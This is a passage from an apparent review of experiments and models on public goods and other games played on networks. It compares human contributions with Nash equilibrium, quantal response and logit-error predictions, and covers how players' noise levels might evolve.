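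In a third set of games, they placed the generous computer players in adjacent pairs. People beside two of them contributed more than people beside none but less than people beside one, which suggests that too much generosity encourages free-riding. People two steps away contributed no more than usual, which is about what the straight-line response above would produce. With five neighbours, one neighbour who always contributes raises a person's probability of contributing by about 5 percentage points. That person in turn raises the next person's probability by only about 0.4 of a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

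These games do not test the theory of imitation on lattices. First, players saw what their neighbours contributed but not what they earned, so they could not deliberately copy the more successful ones. Second, players earned only from their own group, so the game lacked the wider reach that helps contributors when groups overlap. Third, the normalised return was 0.4, but contributors need at least 0.5 in this version of the game, both under weak selection and in the nearly error-free simulations of Flores and colleagues.

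The results only partly fit the logit rule. In a linear game, the rule predicts that players contribute equally often on all five networks, as the participants did. But it also predicts that players ignore their neighbours' choices, and the participants responded to them.

An earlier experiment by Cassar in 2007 seemed to show that structure matters. In a prisoner's dilemma with 18 players, people contributed less on small-world networks than on rings or random networks. Suri and Watts argue that most of the difference was already there in the first rounds, before the network could have had any effect, and then persisted.

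### Nash equilibrium and noisy play in a local public good

In games with several equilibria, experiments can show whether people reach one and which it is. Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, tested Bramoullé and Kranton's model of adjustable contributions. Some 300 people in Utrecht played in groups of four on six different networks, usually for 20 rounds on each. Each chose an effort between 0 and 1 and earned

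72.13 × ln(1 + own effort + neighbours' effort) − 36.07 × own effort

With these payoffs, each player wants a total effort of 1 from themselves and their neighbours.

Only 2.4 per cent of decisions belonged to an exact Nash equilibrium of the whole network, and 5.4 per cent to an approximate one, with every effort within 0.1 of its equilibrium value. Both figures are far above chance, which would produce an exact equilibrium in at most one case in 2,000. Groups stayed in the same exact equilibrium for three or more rounds only five times, and each time every free-rider had at least two contributing neighbours, the condition for stability under small adjustments.

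On the star, where a hub is linked to three leaves, groups sometimes reached the equilibrium in which only the leaves contribute. They never reached the one in which only the hub contributes, although it gives the group higher total earnings.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel compared play with Nash equilibrium and with chance. Their payoffs also allow a comparison with quantal response equilibrium. On the star, one noise level, K = 6 in the experiment's currency, reproduces the average effort of both the hub and the leaves:

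| | Hub's effort | Each leaf's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, leaves work | 0 | 1 |
| Nash equilibrium, hub works | 1 | 0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, K = 6 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Average in the experiment | 0.34 | 0.56 |

When all four players are linked to one another, the same noise level predicts an average effort of 0.40, but people averaged 0.29, close to the Nash value of 0.25. Lowering K to about 1 matches that average but not the individual choices. Fewer than one choice in 1,000 should then be an effort of exactly 1, but 12 per cent were, and another 36 per cent were exactly 0. Many people seem to have settled into either working for everyone or doing nothing, a pattern that independent errors around a common equilibrium do not produce.

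*Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) found much more regular play when people had only two options. In its first experiment, five people on a network each chose to be active or inactive. In one version, activity pays less the more neighbours are active, as in the best-shot game. When players knew the network, every group settled near the same equilibrium. It earned nearly as much in total as the most efficient equilibrium, and mistakes cost less. Less efficient equilibria of the best-shot game have more contributors, so these groups moved toward more contributors, as did the car-sharing friends whose cars break down.

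In the opposite version, where activity pays more when neighbours are active, groups chose the efficient equilibrium but shifted towards the safer one when they were uncertain about the network. So people seem to consider how much a mistake could cost them when they choose between equilibria, which fits the logit rule better than uniform error.

*Social preferences on networks* (Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding concern for others to a network game can leave a single equilibrium where there were several, though it is not necessarily more efficient or more equal.

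### Telling error from kindness

In a linear public goods game, a contribution can be either a mistake or a kind act. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) separated the two by varying the contributor's return and the return to others independently. A participant earned 5 cents for each token kept. Each token contributed paid 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of the group. The contributor's return determines what a contribution costs, and therefore how likely a careless person is to make one. The return to others matters only to people who care about them.

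Thirty-two students each divided 25 tokens in ten such situations, in groups of two or four, without learning what the others had done, so they could not reciprocate. The researchers estimated a logit rule that included kindness. The estimated noise was K = 19 cents, with a standard error of 3, and participants valued a dollar earned by somebody else at 10 cents of their own.

The table compares average contributions in six of the ten situations with what the rule predicts at this K, first for selfish players and then with the estimated kindness:

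| Group size | Cents back to contributor | Cents to each other member | Average tokens given | Noise alone | Noise and kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 13.1 |

Noise alone would produce the same contribution whenever the cost is the same, so it cannot explain why people gave 4.9 tokens in one group of four and 10.5 in another. Kindness alone cannot explain the pattern either. Someone who never made mistakes and valued others' money at 10 per cent of their own would give nothing in the first four situations and everything in the fifth, where 10 per cent of the other person's benefit exceeds the cost.

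The estimate of K depends on the stakes. Giving away all 25 tokens cost a participant between 25 and 75 cents, and the experimenters paid for only one of the ten decisions. The single figure for kindness also does not show the large differences between people. Individual estimates ranged from −0.5 to about 0.45, and three participants never gave anything. As in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, the noise includes whatever the model leaves out.

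### Pairs against groups: the missing experiment

Goeree and colleagues' data allow a small comparison of pairs with groups. In three cases, a token cost the giver the same and produced the same total benefit for others, but the benefit went either to one person or to three. In all three, people gave more when one person received it (7.7 tokens against 4.9, 11.7 against 10.7, and 14.5 against 10.6). The logit model with constant kindness predicts no difference. The researchers fitted the pattern better with a model in which the value of helping others does not rise in proportion to the money they receive.

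This was a one-shot choice without a network. There appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people play pair games and group games on the same network. Some theoretical work makes this comparison. For example, *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) compares the donation game with the public goods game. Theoretical comparisons are often narrow, however. Pérez-Reche notes that Guo and co-authors, who reported that group games let strategies coexist in ways that pair games cannot, had tested only one pair game.

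In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), villagers in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds of a linear public goods game in fixed groups of five. The experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally, so each unit returned 0.4 to its contributor. The groups diverged towards lasting high or low contributions. Selfish logit players would not behave this way, so the result suggests that people respond to one another, but the experiment included no pair games for comparison.

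Because linear group games translate exactly into donation games, an experimenter could keep the network and every payoff the same, and describe the game to some players as a common pot and to others as gifts to particular people. Any difference in play would then come from how people see the situation. Testing whether group payoffs themselves matter would require a nonlinear good. The all-or-nothing good on the triangular lattice would suit this test, because with a benefit of 2.5 times the cost, rare logit errors lead to full contribution in pairs and to free-riding in triples.

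### Would errors persist?

People might stop making errors if errors cost them money. In Traulsen's experiment, choices that imitation did not explain became rarer over 25 rounds. But practice does not always change behaviour. Some of Suri and Watts's players took part in as many as 40 games over several months, and they contributed the same amount as newcomers.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) models how players' carefulness could evolve over many generations. Each player revises their choices by the logit rule with their own payoff sensitivity, 1/K. Players with higher average earnings have more offspring, who inherit their sensitivity with small random changes. The model does not penalize greater sensitivity, so one might expect it to rise without limit.

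In most prisoner's dilemmas, selection favours players who make fewer mistakes. In the linear public goods game, for example, logit co-players do not react to a mistake, so the player who makes it only loses by it. In a group of five with r = 3, a player with K = 0.5 contributes 31 per cent of the time and loses 0.12 a round by doing so, while a player with K = 0.1 loses only 0.007. More careful players therefore spread, though further care gains them little once errors are this rare. The population ends up poorer, because average earnings fall from 0.62 a round when everyone has K = 0.5 to 0.04 when everyone has K = 0.1.

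In other games, a player can earn more by being erratic. One example is the snowdrift game, an anti-coordination game between two players. In the main example of Couto and colleagues, two contributors earn 1 each, two free-riders earn nothing, and when only one contributes, the free-rider earns 1.5 and the contributor 0.1. If a careless player is the only contributor, they lose just 0.1 by stopping, so they often stop by mistake. The careful partner then starts contributing, and the careless player earns 1.5. Contributing by mistake would now lose them 0.5, so they do it less often, and over time they spend more rounds in the better position. In the simulations, sensitivity stopped rising at about 5.6, which corresponds to K = 0.18.

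The two-person best-shot game is a snowdrift game of this kind. In this game, Couto and colleagues' condition for lasting noise is that the cost c exceeds half of the good's value V. On larger networks, the same condition can lead logit players to equilibria with many contributors.

In some stag hunts, the population splits into careless players, who choose almost at random, and careful players, who respond to whoever they meet. A careless and a careful player sometimes reach the better equilibrium together, which two careful players would rarely do if free-riding is the safer choice. Average earnings eventually rise as a result.

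Couto and colleagues expected the advantage of being erratic to weaken in groups, where each player influences the others less. They examined three-player public goods games with linear benefits, diminishing returns and thresholds. Depending on the benefits, sensitivity again rose without limit or settled at a finite value, or the population split into players with different sensitivities.

All of these players meet at random. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó had already let noise levels spread on a lattice, but only in pair games. Nobody seems to have let noise evolve in overlapping groups. Contributors in those groups do best with almost no noise, so the outcome could be quite different.
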